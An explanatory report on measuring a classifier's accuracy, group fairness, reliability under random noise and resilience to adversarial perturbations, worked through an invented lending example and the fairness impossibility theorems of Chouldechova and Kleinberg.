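# Scoring the trustworthiness of a machine learning classifier: accuracy, fairness, reliability and resilience to attack

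## What the four scores measure

A classifier is a computer program that takes a description of a case, such as a photograph, an email or a loan application, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. A machine learning classifier gets its rule for choosing labels from past examples, in a process called training, rather than from a programmer. People often use the labels to make decisions that affect others, so they want to know more than how often the classifier is right. Much of what they want to know concerns four properties: accuracy, fairness between groups, reliability when inputs vary by chance, and resilience when somebody deliberately tampers with the inputs. Each property has at least one formula that gives a score between 0 and 1.

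To get these numbers, a tester runs the trained classifier on a test set, which contains cases that were not used in training and whose correct answers, or true labels, are known. To measure fairness, the tester must also know which cases belong to a protected group, meaning people whom law or policy protects from discrimination based on, for instance, sex or ethnicity. To measure reliability and resilience, the tester makes small changes to the inputs, called perturbations, and checks whether the labels the classifier assigns change. All the results carry sampling error, because another test set from the same population would give slightly different numbers. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time in the long run will score between about 88% and 92% on most test sets of 1,000 cases.

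In an invented example that this report uses often, a lender tests three classifiers, models A, B and C, on the same 1,000 loan applicants, 700 in group 1 and 300 in group 2. The true label is whether the applicant repays. A model approves the loan, which is the favourable decision, when it predicts repayment. The example assumes that the lender knows the outcome for all 1,000 applicants. Real lenders rarely do, because applicants they turn down never get the chance to repay.

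### Four formulas

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) gives one formula for each property. In federated learning, several parties train a model together without handing over their data. Pejo wanted to credit each party for more than its effect on accuracy, and found that the parties' rankings differed a lot from score to score. The formulas also work for classifiers trained in other ways. In them, $M(x)$ is the label that model $M$ gives to case $x$, $y$ is the true label, and the probabilities are shares of the test set.

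Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{accuracy}(M) = \Pr[M(x) = y]$$

For fairness, Pejo uses demographic parity, the condition that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. With $S$ for the protected group and $\hat{y}$ for the favourable decision, the score is one minus the gap between the two rates:

$$\text{fairness}(M) = 1 - \bigl|\Pr[M(x) = \hat{y} \mid x \in S] - \Pr[M(x) = \hat{y} \mid x \notin S]\bigr|$$

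A lender that approves both groups at the same rate scores 1, and one that approves everybody in one group and nobody in the other scores 0. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap, the score doesn't show which group the lender approves less often.

For reliability, the tester adds random noise $n$ to each input, runs the model again and compares the new label with the old one. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$:

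$$\text{reliability}(M) = 1 - \Pr[M(x) \neq M(x+n)], \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)$$

The noise represents ordinary mishaps. Pejo mentions camera shake, background sound in a recording and data entry errors. For the lender, it might be a slightly mistyped income.

Resilience replaces the random noise with a change $a$ that an attacker picks in order to cause an error:

$$\text{resilience}(M) = 1 - \Pr[M(x) \neq M(x+a) \mid M(x) = y]$$

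Pejo's attack is projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the input in many small steps. Each step moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, while the total change stays within a limit called the attack budget. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the count to cases the model got right before the attack.

That restriction addresses Pejo's objection that accuracy confounds most existing measures. A model that is more accurate on clean inputs is nearly always more accurate on noisy or attacked inputs too, so a good result may only reflect the model's higher accuracy on clean inputs. Pejo's reliability formula avoids the problem in another way, by leaving out the true label.

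The fairness formula doesn't contain the true label either, so a lender can compute fairness and reliability in these forms for applicants whose outcome nobody knows, including everyone it refused. The drawback is that fairness, reliability and resilience mean little without accuracy next to them. A fourth model that refused all 1,000 applicants would get a perfect 1 for all three, because both groups would have the same approval rate, zero, and neither noise nor an attack would ever change a decision. Its accuracy would be just the share of applicants who don't repay.

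The scores also depend on the noise level and the attack budget, and raising either will generally lower them. Pejo set the noise level $\sigma$ to 0.1 throughout, but gave the attacker a budget of 0.3 on images and tabular records and only 0.0015 on film reviews. Readers can't compare a reported "resilience 0.75" with other results unless the tester also names the attack and its budget.

### A worked example with six points

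Pejo illustrates the formulas with six points, each green or red, where red is the favourable label. The model misclassifies only points 3 and 4. Since there are only two colours, this determines all of its predictions.

| Point | True label | Predicted label | In the protected group | Noise can change the prediction | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | green | yes | yes | yes |
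| 2 | red | red | yes | no | no |
| 3 | green | red | no | yes | already wrong |
| 4 | red | green | yes | yes | already wrong |
| 5 | red | red | no | no | no |
| 6 | green | green | no | no | no |

The model classifies 4 of the 6 points correctly, so its accuracy is 0.67. It predicts red for one of the three points in the protected group (point 2) and two of the three outside it (points 3 and 5). The gap between these rates is 0.33, which makes the fairness score 0.67.

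Noise can change the prediction at points 1, 3 and 4, with a different probability at each. The average probability of a change across all six points is 0.09, so the three probabilities must add up to roughly 0.54, and reliability is 0.91. Pejo describes these changes as misclassifications, which is slightly inaccurate. The model already misclassifies points 3 and 4 without noise, and since there are only two colours, a change there would correct the prediction. It would still lower the score, because the formula compares the prediction under noise with the model's original prediction, not with the true colour.

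Only points 1, 2, 5 and 6 count toward resilience. The attack succeeds at point 1 and fails at the other three, so its success rate is 0.25 and resilience is 0.75.

The caption of Pejo's figure gives the values for fairness (0.33), reliability (0.09) and resilience (0.25) before they are subtracted from 1, so lower is better, unlike with accuracy. The 0.09 for reliability means that noise leaves the model's predictions unchanged 91% of the time, not that the model is very unstable.

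### Other meanings of the same words

Many authors group reliability and resilience together as "robustness". Pejo's objection to this seems right, because random noise and a deliberate attack can give opposite results on the same model. Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) explains the difference using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model's prediction wrong. Worst-case robustness depends on whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of the input, while probabilistic robustness depends on the proportion of nearby inputs that are adversarial examples. Suppose that around every loan application, one variant in a million gets a different decision. Random noise will almost never hit that variant, so reliability is close to 1, but an attacker who can find it every time brings resilience down to 0.

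Zhao's model-wide version of the probabilistic measure is the same as Pejo's reliability. It is the chance that a prediction stays the same under random perturbation, averaged over all the inputs the model may receive. Zhao calls it "total statistical robustness" and notes that other authors call it "reliability".

"Reliability" has at least three other meanings, so a reader can easily mistake one paper's meaning for another's.

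The oldest definition of reliability comes from engineering. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, uses the definition from an international standard, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a claim of reliability is meaningful only once someone has stated what counts as a failure, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence for it. Pejo's score is a narrow special case of this, in which a failure is a changed label, the condition is Gaussian noise of a certain size, and time is not considered.

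Statisticians use "reliability" to mean calibration, which is a property of predicted probabilities, not of labels. A model is well calibrated if, among the applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% do repay. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) split a model's average loss (a penalty for poor probability forecasts) into parts and call the part due to miscalibration "reliability". They also give an example of a perfectly calibrated model that cannot tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Two kinds of case are equally common, the event happens in 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the model predicts 50% every time.

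In its broadest use, reliability is an umbrella term. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, place calibration under predictability, and leave deliberate attacks out of their tests. Their robustness measures differ from Pejo's reliability because they divide accuracy under perturbation by accuracy without it, and cap the result at 1. If noise turned 20 of the lender's correct decisions into errors and 20 of its errors into correct decisions, this ratio would stay at 1, while Pejo's reliability would be 0.96, since 40 of 1,000 decisions changed. Which measure is better depends on whether the use calls for tracking the total number of errors, which stayed the same, or the number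 of people who got a different answer because of noise.

The meaning of "resilience" varies less, though NIST defines it more broadly than Pejo does. NIST's definition covers any unexpected adverse event or change in a system's surroundings. It also includes the ability to return to normal function afterwards, which a test that only counts successful attacks cannot measure.

### Scores for single predictions, and people's trust

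All four formulas rate a model as a whole. A doctor with one patient, or a loan officer with one file, may care more about whether this particular prediction is sound, and there is a separate family of scores for that. The best-known has a confusing name. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define a "trust score" for one prediction at a time:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

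Each distance is measured from the new case to the nearest training example of a class, after outliers are removed. Suppose a model predicts that an applicant will repay, and the applicant is at a distance of 2 from the nearest past repayer and 6 from the nearest defaulter. The trust score is 6 divided by 2, or 3, which is reassuring. If the model had predicted default, the score would be 2 divided by 6, or about 0.33, and the lender might ask a person to review the application.

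In experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score often identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own stated confidence did, although it worked less well on inputs with very many features. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data, but even that classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) applies the score to individual test cases when the true label is unavailable.

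Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, compare two other ways to rate single predictions, both of which they call measures of "reliability". One estimates how uncertain a prediction is, and the other estimates how wrong the learned model could be before that prediction would change. Neither was better on every dataset they tested, and combining the two was usually the best option or close to it.

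Trust in the everyday sense is separate from all four scores because it belongs to the person, not the model. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and both of these from trust and the behaviour that may follow. These are only loosely linked, since people sometimes abandon an accurate system after seeing it fail once and sometimes trust a poor one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to whether they do. High marks on all four scores would therefore give the lender some evidence about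 a model, but would not show that its loan officers will use the model well.

### Privacy, explainability and accountability

Accuracy, fairness, reliability and resilience are a selection from longer lists. The NIST chapter lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety, privacy, fairness, validity with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. There is no agreed list. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares five lists. Fairness and privacy appear on all five in some form, accountability on four, and explainability on only two.

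A tester can compute all four scores from the model, a test set with true labels and group membership, and some means of altering the inputs. These aren't enough to measure accountability, which concerns who answers for a decision and whether the person affected can challenge it. Two lenders could run the same model and differ completely in accountability. Explainability depends partly on the audience, so NIST recommends fitting the description to the user's role, knowledge and skill. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to an applicant. Safety is also hard to measure with a test set because, as Zhao points out, it is a property of the whole system, including its fail-safes and the people who oversee it.

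The case for leaving out privacy is weaker. Pejo suggests scoring it by the success rate of a membership inference attack, but leaves this to future work. In such an attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The test needs access to training records as well as a test set, and it would cover only part of what NIST means by privacy, which also includes consent and people's control over facts about themselves.

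Even when a property has a score, the formula may measure only part of it. NIST notes that a system with balanced predictions across groups can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. For example, a lender could approve both groups at the same rate and score 1 for fairness, yet take applications through a web form that a blind applicant cannot fill in.

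## Scoring accuracy and group fairness from one table of errors

A tester can score accuracy and group fairness from one run of the classifier on the unaltered test set by sorting the results by group, true label and decision. The table below shows the results for the lender's model A. "Creditworthy" means that the applicant repays.

| | Creditworthy, approved | Creditworthy, refused | Not creditworthy, approved | Not creditworthy, refused | Total |
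|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 410 | 20 | 10 | 260 | 700 |
| Group 2 | 138 | 12 | 18 | 132 | 300 |
| Both | 548 | 32 | 28 | 392 | 1,000 |

With approval as the positive decision, the four middle columns hold the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Nearly every measure in this section is built from four rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share it refuses, so the two add up to 1.
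- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom the model approves.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- The base rate is the share of a group that is creditworthy, whatever the model decides.

Model A labels 548 + 392 = 940 applicants correctly, so its accuracy is 0.94.

### When another measure should replace accuracy

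Accuracy counts rejecting a good customer and approving a loan that goes bad as one error each, but few lenders would find them equally expensive. In criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling somebody high-risk. A tester who knows the costs can multiply the number of each type of error by its cost and compare models by their totals.

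Accuracy is even less useful when one class is rare. Suppose the lender also screens 1,000 applications for fraud, and 10 of them are fraudulent. A detector that never flags anything is right 990 times. A detector that catches 8 of the 10 frauds and raises 20 false alarms is right only 978 times, so it has lower accuracy than the detector that catches no fraud. Three common alternative measures rank the second detector higher.

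| Measure | Model A (loans) | Flags nothing | Catches 8 of 10 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.990 | 0.978 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.939 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| F1 | 0.948 | 0 | 0.421 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.877 | 0 (by convention) | 0.470 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the model gets right, so each class has equal weight regardless of its size. It suits a tester who cares equally about both classes, but it can be high even when most of the model's flags are false alarms. The useful detector scores 0.89, although 20 of its 28 flags are wrong.

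F1 combines precision and the true positive rate, and ignores true negatives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 fits tasks such as search or fraud detection, where the number of ordinary cases the model left alone doesn't matter. The score depends on which class the tester calls positive. If honest applications are the positive class, the detector that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0.995 and the useful one gets 0.989.

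The Matthews correlation coefficient avoids that problem, because swapping the two classes leaves it unchanged. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the numbers of truly positive and truly negative cases, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the numbers that the model labels positive and negative, the formula is

$$\text{Matthews coefficient} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{n_+ \, n_- \, m_+ \, m_-}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a classifier whose decisions have no correlation with the true labels. Cortez and Krishnamoorthy (2025) write in *Weighted MCC* that it can do better than F1 or accuracy on imbalanced classes, partly because it draws on both classes while the other two focus on the positive one. This is true of F1, but accuracy counts both classes in proportion to their size, so the 990 honest applications affect it far more than the 10 fraudulent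 ones. Cortez and Krishnamoorthy introduce a version of MCC that gives each case its own weight, which a lender could use to make a mistake on a large loan count for more.

F1 and the Matthews coefficient both change with the base rate, so they are poor measures for comparing results from different test sets. If 100 of the 1,000 applications were fraudulent and the useful detector kept the same error rates, its F1 would rise from 0.42 to about 0.81, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.89.

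All these measures evaluate decisions. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as a probability of repayment, and approve everyone above a cutoff. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank applicants. It is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, counting a tie as half. The AUC is useful when the lender has not settled on a cutoff or expects to change it. It can't be calculated from model A's table of errors, which records decisions at only one cutoff.

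Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Testers usually group cases into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that turned out positive. Suppose a model gives 200 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 170 of them (85%) repay. It gives another 100 a 40% chance, and 50 of them (50%) repay. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of applicants, is a calibration error of 0.067.

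A model can have a higher AUC than another but be less well calibrated. In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) simulated 400 datasets of 15,000 cases each and compared three classifiers: the best possible one, one that ranked cases correctly but gave wrong probabilities, and one built to be calibrated but poor at ranking. With the best cutoff for each, the miscalibrated classifier was about as useful as the best possible one, and the calibrated one was consistently worse. A tester relying on calibration error and accuracy would have chosen the wrong model. Vashistha and Farahi also proved that correct ranking is enough for the best decisions whenever the best rule is a cutoff, so they recommend AUC.

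This result assumes that someone tunes the cutoff to the model. If a lender's policy is to approve anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, the cutoff is already fixed, and a model that overestimates those chances will approve too many people, however well it ranks them. A lender that sets interest rates from the predicted risk also needs accurate probabilities. Both lenders should check calibration as well as AUC.

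### Five fairness definitions and their scores

The same table gives at least five fairness scores for model A. Each is one minus the gap between the groups, as in the parity formula in the previous section.

| What should be equal | Name of the condition | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Demographic parity | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.920 |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity | 0.953 | 0.920 | 0.967 |
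| False positive rate | Predictive equality | 0.037 | 0.120 | 0.917 |
| Accuracy | Equal accuracy | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.943 |
| Precision | Predictive parity | 0.976 | 0.885 | 0.908 |

A sixth condition, equalized odds, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. If the score is based on the larger of the two gaps, model A scores 0.917.

The same decisions score from 0.908 to 0.967 depending on the fairness definition, so a lender that picked its definition after seeing the results could report the highest score. Pejo used only demographic parity and expected another definition to make "subtle but meaningful" differences to the results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a single measure can hide the trade-off a practitioner most needs to see, so it reports gaps in both approval rates and error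 rates for every dataset.

The scores also don't show whom the errors harm. Model A refuses creditworthy people in group 2 more often, which harms them. It also approves uncreditworthy people in group 2 more often, which looks lenient but may harm those who default. Together, the two gaps suggest that model A is worse at telling good risks from bad in group 2, rather than simply biased against the group.

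Dividing one rate by the other instead of subtracting can again change how fair the classifier looks. The true positive rates differ by only 3.3 points, which gives the best score in the table. But the corresponding false negative rates are 4.7% and 8.0%, so a creditworthy applicant in group 2 is 1.7 times as likely to be turned away as one in group 1. Most researchers use the difference, but some prefer the ratio, as in *No-Free-Fairness* (2026).

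The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law has a four-fifths rule, under which hiring a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group counts as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness researchers now also use this threshold well beyond hiring. Model A's ratio of approval rates is 0.52 / 0.60 = 0.87, which passes.

Models trained on real data often fail by a wide margin. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.078 by sex and 0.386 by race for a system trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The system selected only 12.8% of people. About a third of the people in the dataset are women, so a ratio of 0.078 would mean selecting roughly 18% of the men and 1.4% of the women. That difference of about 17 points would give a parity score of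 0.83, which looks respectable even though the system would reject almost every woman. The ratio is therefore a much better warning than the parity score when favourable decisions are rare.

All of these numbers also depend on the cutoff. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that the usual measures assess a model together with a decision rule, so a lender that becomes more cautious can look more or less fair even if its scores stay the same. Their alternative uses no cutoff and compares how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual outcomes in each group. On US mortgage data, it ranked four models differently than the classical measures did.

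### Why a perfect classifier scores only 0.886 on parity

A classifier that made no errors would approve exactly the creditworthy applicants, who make up 430 of the 700 in group 1 (61.4%) and 150 of the 300 in group 2 (50%). The gap of 11.4 percentage points would give it a parity score of 0.886, below model A's 0.920. It would score 1 on the other four definitions.

An equation in Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, makes the reason plain. With $p$ for the base rate of a group,

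$$\text{approval rate} = p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$$

For group 1 this gives 0.586 + 0.014 = 0.600, and for group 2 it gives 0.460 + 0.060 = 0.520. A perfect classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so each group's approval rate equals its base rate, and the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates. Model A has a smaller gap only because of its mistakes. In group 1 it wrongly refuses 20 people and wrongly approves 10, so it approves 10 fewer people than are creditworthy. In group 2 it approves 6 more than are creditworthy.

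The equation also shows when parity and equalized odds can hold together. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

$$\text{gap in approval rates} = (p_1 - p_2)(TPR - FPR)$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier with equal TPR and FPR approves good and bad risks at the same rate, so it is no better than approving applicants at random.

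Bargh and colleagues give the example of an invented bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 younger ones. A screening model with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups passes 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the younger ones. In another version, the bank passes 30% of each group and keeps the TPR at 0.7. To do this, it must pass 26% of the younger applicants who won't repay, compared with 10% of the experienced applicants who won't.

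### The case for parity and the case for equal error rates

A perfect classifier is one that always agrees with the labels, but the labels may carry past discrimination, so its poor mark is not a decisive objection to parity. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives examples from policing and medicine. Police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black citizens, and groups that get worse medical care have more undiagnosed illnesses. A classifier that reproduces such labels perfectly also reproduces their bias, yet it scores as fair on every measure that uses the labels.

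Several recent experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls it the "biased ruler effect". The task was to mark which pixels of a picture belong to an object, and the experimenters deliberately corrupted the labels for one group. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of faces, the gap measured against the corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the real gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. In hiring, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a large study of age discrimination. After the researchers equalised the base rates, some classifiers looked unbiased, but correcting the labels in the test data revealed a disparity of 10%. In some conditions the measured discrimination changed direction.

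Lending is a less clear case, since whether somebody repaid is recorded. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates loans in which men and women repay at different rates, and separates two explanations. The difference may be real and result from past discrimination, for example if women have had less chance to build up savings. Or the recorded repayments may be a skewed measure of how creditworthy people are. In the simulations with skewed records, the only remedies that worked were adjusting the decisions to meet parity and leaving sex out of the model's inputs. If the difference is real, parity means lending more to people who will struggle to repay. A lender or legislator might still want that to correct a past injustice, but nobody can settle that question from the test data.

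Parity can also be computed without true labels, which Bargh and colleagues give as a reason for its wide use in law and public administration. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for instance, asks for an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to select people for investigation. Error rates require true labels for everyone, but lenders usually have them only for accepted applicants.

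The argument for error-rate measures, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) put it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, is that, given the correct answer for a person, the chance of a mistake should not depend on the person's group. Parity does not ensure this. Suppose the lender raised model A's parity score from 0.92 to 1 by approving 24 more people in group 2, picked at random from the 144 it had refused. On average, 2 of them would be creditworthy and 22 would not, and 10 creditworthy people would still be refused. Accuracy would fall from 0.94 to 0.92, and the false positive rate in group 2 would rise from 0.12 to about 0.27.

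*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to how well the group is treated, because it depends heavily on how risk is spread within the group. If 150 more people from group 2 applied to the lender, all clearly unable to repay, and model A refused them all, the group's false positive rate would drop from 0.12 to 0.06, although none of the original 300 applicants would get a different answer. Making predictions worse can also lower a group's false positive rate in some circumstances. These are good reasons to use other measures alongside error rates, but perhaps not to abandon error rates, because the 12 creditworthy applicants refused in group 2 still have a valid complaint, however risk is spread within their group.

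The choice of fairness measure therefore has to depend on how the classifier is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Chouldechova considers parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. There is a reasonable case for putting error rates first in lending, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost different amounts and different people bear those costs.

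### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. With reoffending as the positive class, ProPublica had found unequal false positive rates and Northpointe had found equal precision.

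Both were right, and Chouldechova showed that they could hardly have been otherwise. The proof needs only the definitions. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$:

1. The number of true positives is $TP = N p\,(1 - FNR)$.
2. Precision is $PPV = TP/(TP+FP)$, which rearranges to $FP = TP \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$.
3. The group has $N(1-p)$ negatives, so $FPR = FP / \bigl(N(1-p)\bigr)$.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

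$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

For group 1 of the lender's applicants, the three factors are 430/270, 10/410 and 410/430. Their product is 10/270, or 0.037, which matches the table.

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal for both. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if their base rates are equal too, or if the classifier makes no false positives. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 Florida defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the first factor is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have had to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

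When two groups have different base rates, changing one group's cutoff to equalize error rates makes precision unequal. In a numerical example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a single cutoff gives groups A and B similar precision (73.1% and 68.5%) but very different false positive rates (26.7% and 9.3%) and false negative rates (28.2% and 52.6%). A lower cutoff for group B brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to group A's. Chouldechova's equation implies base rates of about 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With those base rates, the lower cutoff reduces group B's precision to about 54%, so a positive prediction is much less likely to be correct for someone in group B than for someone in group A.

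Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, whatever the cutoff. They ask for three things:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.8, 80% are positive.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the same for people who are truly negative.

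Their theorem states that all three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate. It assumes only that everybody has a true label and belongs to one of two groups, and that the score depends on a person's recorded features, which may or may not reveal the group. The theorem holds even if the scorer knows exactly how common positives are for every combination of features, so it also applies to real scorers, who know less, whether they are computers or people.

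The core of the proof fits the lender in two lines. Let $x$ be the average score of people who default and $y$ the average score of people who repay. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

$$0.386\,x + 0.614\,y = 0.614 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5\,x + 0.5\,y = 0.5$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but is useless to the lender.

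In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend the conflict to the whole family of fairness definitions. They consider three conditions on a score: it has the same distribution in both groups (the counterpart of parity), it has the same distribution in both groups within each true class (the counterpart of equalized odds), and a given score means the same chance of a positive in both groups. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can meet at most one of these conditions.

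They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. As long as the groups differ in their recorded features, some further criterion will be violated, even with equal base rates. But the theorem counts any measurable difference between the groups as a violation, including differences that nobody would think unjust. In their experiment on the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after just two well-chosen criteria. Even so, passing several tests does not prove that a lender's classifier is fair.

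### How much conflict remains when near-equality is enough

These theorems concern exact equality, which nobody finds in a test set. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem doesn't directly give a practical tolerance, and later researchers have tried to supply one.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners often accept a gap of a few percentage points. They counted the combinations of error rates and precision, in one-point steps, that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many workable combinations as long as the base rates were less than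 20 points apart.

For the version with accuracy in place of precision, Bell and colleagues derived a formula. If $\gamma$ is the tolerated gap in accuracy, FPR and FNR, and $\varepsilon_p$ is the difference in base rates, the share of all pairs of FPR and FNR that can meet the three tolerances is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\varepsilon_p} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{\varepsilon_p^2}$$

The lender's base rates differ by 11.4 points. With a tolerance of five points, the result is 0.98, so almost any pair of error rates is compatible with near-equality on all three measures.

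Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for a selection of people that would keep the gaps between groups in precision and both error rates within tolerance. On Taiwanese loan data, where the base rates for women and men differ by 3.3 points, such a selection existed for every number of people they tried. None existed for a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates for urban and rural pupils differ by 18.4 points. No selection worked for another Ukrainian exam either, where girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points but both base rates were low.

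These searches used the true labels to pick the people. They show that a fair selection exists, but a lender that has to decide before anyone has repaid may have no way to find it. So the reply rebuts the claim that the definitions are hopelessly incompatible, though its result is weaker than its title suggests.

Matsui Smola and Smola offer a bound that a tester can apply to a finished model. For yes-or-no decisions, it says that

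$$|TPR - FPR| \;\le\; \frac{\text{gap in approval rates} + \text{larger gap in TPR or FPR}}{\text{gap in base rates}}$$

in each group. The left-hand side measures how well the model separates good risks from bad. Model A manages 0.916 in group 1, so its two gaps must add up to at least 0.916 × 0.114 = 0.105. They actually add up to 0.080 + 0.083 = 0.163. More than a third of that total is avoidable as far as the bound is concerned.

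If model A had the same precision and true positive rate in group 2 as in group 1, Chouldechova's equation would require a false positive rate of 0.023 in group 2, compared with 0.037 in group 1. The gap would be 1.4 percentage points, whereas the actual gap is 8.3. Most of the unfairness in model A's table therefore does not follow from the impossibility theorem, and better data about group 2 might remove a good deal of it.

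### Small, unlabelled and artificial groups

Even a well-chosen definition of fairness needs enough people in each group. The false positive rate for group 2 is calculated from 18 wrong approvals among 150 people, and sampling error alone could move it by several percentage points. Splitting the applicants further soon makes the rates unreliable. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, with an average of 25 applicants each. If ten of the 25 are uncreditworthy, one extra approval changes their false positive rate by ten points.

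Combinations still matter, because a model can treat women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average and yet fail women from one minority. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) tests every combination of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data while allowing for chance. It traces the high false positive rate among Black defendants to the younger ones in particular. It also finds groups whose precision is at least five points below average, although the makers of COMPAS had used precision to defend it. Bell and colleagues add that the largest difference in base rates between combined groups is always at least as large as the difference between the groups they come from, so the conflict between definitions of fairness tends to get worse with each split.

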